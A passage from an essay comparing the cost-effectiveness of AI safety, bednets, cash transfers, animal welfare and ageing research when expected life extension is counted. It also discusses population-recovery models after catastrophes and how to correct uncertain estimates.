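The calculation assumes that children in malarial regions are as likely as anyone else to get life extension. They may not be, since many of them now lack even very cheap medicines. If the average probability across the world remains 20% but such a child's chance is 10%, the value of AI safety relative to bednets rises by a factor of about 2.6. The factor is 3.8 if her chance is 5%, and the full 7.8 if she has no chance.

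If poor countries had no access to life extension, the average p would probably be lower too. If half of humanity had no access and the other half had a 20% chance, p would be 10% overall. The value of AI safety relative to bednets would then rise by a factor of 4.4.

Late treatment matters much less for young children than for adults. A three-year-old who waits 40 years for the medicine will be only 43 when it arrives. If her country gets it 40 years after everyone else, AI safety gains on bednets by a factor of only about 1.5. If the whole world has to wait 40 years, the assumption favours bednets, since about half of the people alive today would die before the medicine arrived. With p at 20%, the average person could then expect about 178 years, 4.5 times as many as without life extension, while the child could expect 340, or 5.2 times as many.

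So the assumption gives AI safety a large advantage over bednets only if the children whom bednets save are much less likely than other people to get the medicine. In that case AI safety moves up the ranking because the people it saves include those who can afford to live for centuries. A donor may not want to treat this as a reason to give less to children in poor countries, and could instead try to get them the medicine.

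### Do longtermists have the same problem?

Longtermists usually argue that extinction is uniquely bad because it prevents all future generations, while humanity would recover from a smaller disaster. Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, accept that future people count equally but question whether the population would recover. If it doesn't, ordinary life-saving also has some of the long-run benefits that longtermists credit to preventing extinction.

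The long-term value ratio is a way to compare risks. It divides the share of all present and future lives that a disaster would take by the share of present lives it would take. Extinction takes 100% of both, so its ratio is 1. If a disaster kills 10% of people and the population soon recovers, the ratio is close to 0. If the population stays 10% smaller for the rest of history, the ratio is 1, as it is for extinction.

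Alexandrie and Eden get from this ratio to cost-effectiveness by assuming that policymakers care only about present lives and spend efficiently. The last dollar spent on each risk would then do equal good for people now alive, so a longtermist with a small budget should add her money wherever the ratio is highest.

The ratio depends on how many children the survivors have, and Alexandrie and Eden compare three models:

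- If social norms determine family size, the survivors have as many children as they would have had anyway. The population stays smaller by the same proportion, and the ratio is 1.
- In the Malthusian model, natural resources limit the population. The survivors have more land and other resources each, so they have more children until the population recovers, and the ratio is below 1.
- In the Barro-Becker model, parents weigh children against consumption. A shortage of workers raises wages, which lets parents afford more children but also makes time away from work more costly. With the parameters Alexandrie and Eden choose, disasters that kill more than about 13% of people reduce the population even more in the long run, so the ratio rises above 1.

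They warn against relying on the exact figures from the third model. Their more robust argument is about disasters that destroy people and capital in equal proportion. If a nuclear war killed half of humanity and destroyed half of all factories, homes and machines, each survivor would have about as much capital as before. Wages would not change, so in standard economic models people would have no new reason to have more children. Alexandrie adds in a summary that even the Malthusian model predicts no recovery if natural resources are lost in the same proportion.

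Alexandrie and Eden also work out the cost of an intervention with this kind of lasting effect. Saving a life with bednets costs about $5,000, and giving the person saved an average share of the world's capital costs another $40,000. A $100 donation therefore saves about 0.0022 of a life, which permanently increases the population by a fraction equal to 0.0022 divided by 8 billion. If 10^24 people will live in the future, that adds 275 billion lives. Greaves and MacAskill estimated that spending $100 on preventing pandemics would add about 200 million.

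Alexandrie and Eden don't take the result literally, since it requires the Barro-Becker model to hold for as long as humanity lasts. They also note that AI could bring back Malthusian conditions if machine labour and capital grew until land or energy ran short. The population might then recover from smaller disasters, which would again set extinction apart from them.

The near-termist version of the argument is stronger because it counts the child's own later years instead of her descendants, so it doesn't need a theory of how many children people have over millions of years. It only requires that the child live until the medicine arrives and then receive it.

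We can adapt their ratio to the longevity assumption by counting life-years instead of lives. Preventing extinction again has a ratio of 1. With p at 20%, saving the child has a ratio of (332/312) / (65/40), or about 0.65, the reciprocal of the gain of 1.5. This ratio measures only how far the assumption moves the ranking. It would give the ranking itself only if AI safety and bednets cost the same per ordinary life-year, and the estimates don't support that.

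### Where does the ranking move more?

Longer lifespans add almost nothing to the value of causes that save no lives. If a cash gift makes a poor family better off for five years, the benefit is the same whether they die at 70 or at 1,400. Morphine for a woman dying of cancer also relieves the same pain either way. With p at 20%, the value of AI safety relative to these causes rises by the full factor of 7.8, and the relative value of bednets rises by a factor of about 5.1. Both increases are smaller relative to cash if cash also prevents deaths, for example by paying for food or medical care.

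Animal welfare loses ground for the same reason, since farmed animals aren't expected to receive life-extending treatments. On the rough 2022 figures, animal welfare and AI safety were almost level. Multiplying the value of human lives by 7.8 would put AI safety ahead by a factor of about 9. That may not settle the comparison, since one commenter on those figures thought that work against factory farming could be 10 to 1,000 times as cost-effective as reducing existential risk if future people don't count.

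Counting extended lifespans raises the value of preventing other catastrophes by at least as much as it raises the value of AI safety. A pandemic that killed everyone would take the same 312 years from the average person as extinction caused by AI. If people now alive had ordinary lifespans, a nuclear war that killed 5 billion of the 8 billion would be about 63% as bad for them as extinction. With extended lifespans, it would be about 95% as bad if it also destroyed the survivors' chance of life extension. In that case, the assumption raises the value of preventing nuclear war relative to AI safety by a factor of about 1.5.

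| Cause, with p at 20% | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| Saving a 70-year-old for ten years, if the medicine would arrive in time | 29 |
| Preventing a nuclear war that kills 5 billion and ends the survivors' chance of life extension | 12 |
| Preventing an AI catastrophe or a pandemic that kills everyone | 7.8 |
| Saving a young child with bednets | 5.1 |
| Cash for poor families, pain relief, animal welfare | about 1 |

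Work that makes life extension more likely gains most of all, because nearly all its value depends on the centuries it might add. If the risk of AI catastrophe is x, the average person can expect:

(1 − x) × [B + p × (L − B)] years

Suppose x is 10% and p is 20%. Cutting x by one percentage point adds about 3.1 years, while raising p by one percentage point adds 0.90 × 0.01 × 1,360, or about 12.2 years. Raising p by a point therefore adds about four times as much as cutting x by a point, and it continues to add more until p reaches about 87%. Anyone who uses the assumption to promote AI safety should also ask whether the money would do more good in ageing research.

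That depends on how much it costs to raise p by a percentage point, and nobody has a good estimate. If powerful AI will soon do most biological research, work by people today may make little difference. The most useful work would then be whatever AI can't easily speed up, such as following people for decades to learn which changes in the body predict an early death.

Helping people get the treatments could be as valuable as reducing AI risk. Suppose there is a 25% chance that the medicine will exist in time and 80% of people would get it if it did, so that p is 20%. Raising the share who get it from 80% to 81% would add about 3.1 years to the average life, the same as cutting AI risk by one percentage point. A donor can also wait to see whether the medicine works before paying for access, whereas AI safety work has to come before the catastrophe.

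### How much weight should one uncertain number have?

*How much should we value life?*, an essay, shows how a single guess about lifespan can determine many personal decisions. Its author supposes a 10% chance of living for 100,000 years, which gives an expected 10,000 years. Driving then seems too dangerous, because the yearly cost of risking a fatal crash rises from about $250 to about $25,000. (If the cost rose in proportion to lifespan, it would be $50,000.) Paying for cryonics also seems sensible and returning to normal life during the COVID-19 pandemic seems reckless, and a larger guess could justify almost any precaution.

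A donor can roughly check her multiplier for AI safety against her own behaviour. If she thinks p is 20% and counts every year equally, she should value her own life 7.8 times as much as she did before, and put the cost of a year's driving risk at about $1,950. If she drives as much as ever, she may not really believe the forecast, or she may give much less weight to her distant years. Either would lower the multiplier she should use.

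The multiplier depends only on the average estimate of p, so uncertainty about p does not by itself justify the further penalty that some people would apply for weak evidence. If a donor set p at 20% because ageing may be incurable or the medicine may come too late, reducing the multiplier because life extension is speculative would count the same doubts twice.

A penalty makes more sense if the estimate is likely to be too high. People who expect to live for centuries may be unusually hopeful, and donors who search for the best cause will tend to choose one that somebody has overestimated. Suppose ten causes are equally good but each estimate could be wrong by a factor of 10. The cause with the highest estimate will look far better than the rest.

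One way to correct for this is to combine the estimate with what the donor would have believed without it. Suppose she would have expected AI safety's value relative to cash transfers to stay the same, give or take a factor of 3, and she thinks the calculated 7.8-fold gain could be wrong by a factor of 10. If she weights the two by their reliability on a logarithmic scale, she gets a gain of about 1.5-fold. If she considers the calculation as reliable as her starting belief, she gets about 2.8-fold. These inputs are only illustrations, and someone who already expected powerful AI to transform medicine would start with a higher figure and make a smaller correction.

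*Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* gives a different reason for caution. Its author argues that when we can measure an intervention's effects accurately, as in global health, they fade to nothing within a few years or decades at most. The author therefore approves of a model by the research group Rethink Priorities that gives work on existential risk no effect after the year 3023. The same cutoff would reduce L from 1,400 to a little over 700 years, and the full factor from 35 to about 18.

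But past experience may be a poor guide here. The effects of a bednet fade partly because the child it saves eventually grows old and dies. If medicine stopped people ageing, the effects could last as long as she lived. The record of fading effects is better evidence against claims that a policy or an institution will still be working as intended in a thousand years.

The clearest way to deal with these disagreements is to report results with and without the assumption. A useful estimate would start with ordinary lifespans, as Lewis does, and then add life extension, stating the values of p and L, any discount rate, and whether people saved by rival causes also get life extension. Readers who think p is 2% could then work out their own result. For Shulman and Thornley's package, the calculation with life extension is hardly necessary, because the benefits to people alive today exceed the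 costs even with ordinary lifespans, if lives are valued as US agencies value them.

Reporting both results would also show which choices depend on the assumption. A donor choosing between AI safety and cash transfers may well change her mind if she accepts a p of 20%. If she is choosing between AI safety and bednets, and children in poor countries will have the same access to the medicine as everyone else, the assumption changes her decision only if bednets beat AI safety by a factor of less than about 1.5 when lifespans are ordinary. Published guesses about tractability differ by far more than that, so she would learn more from better evidence about what safety work achieves.
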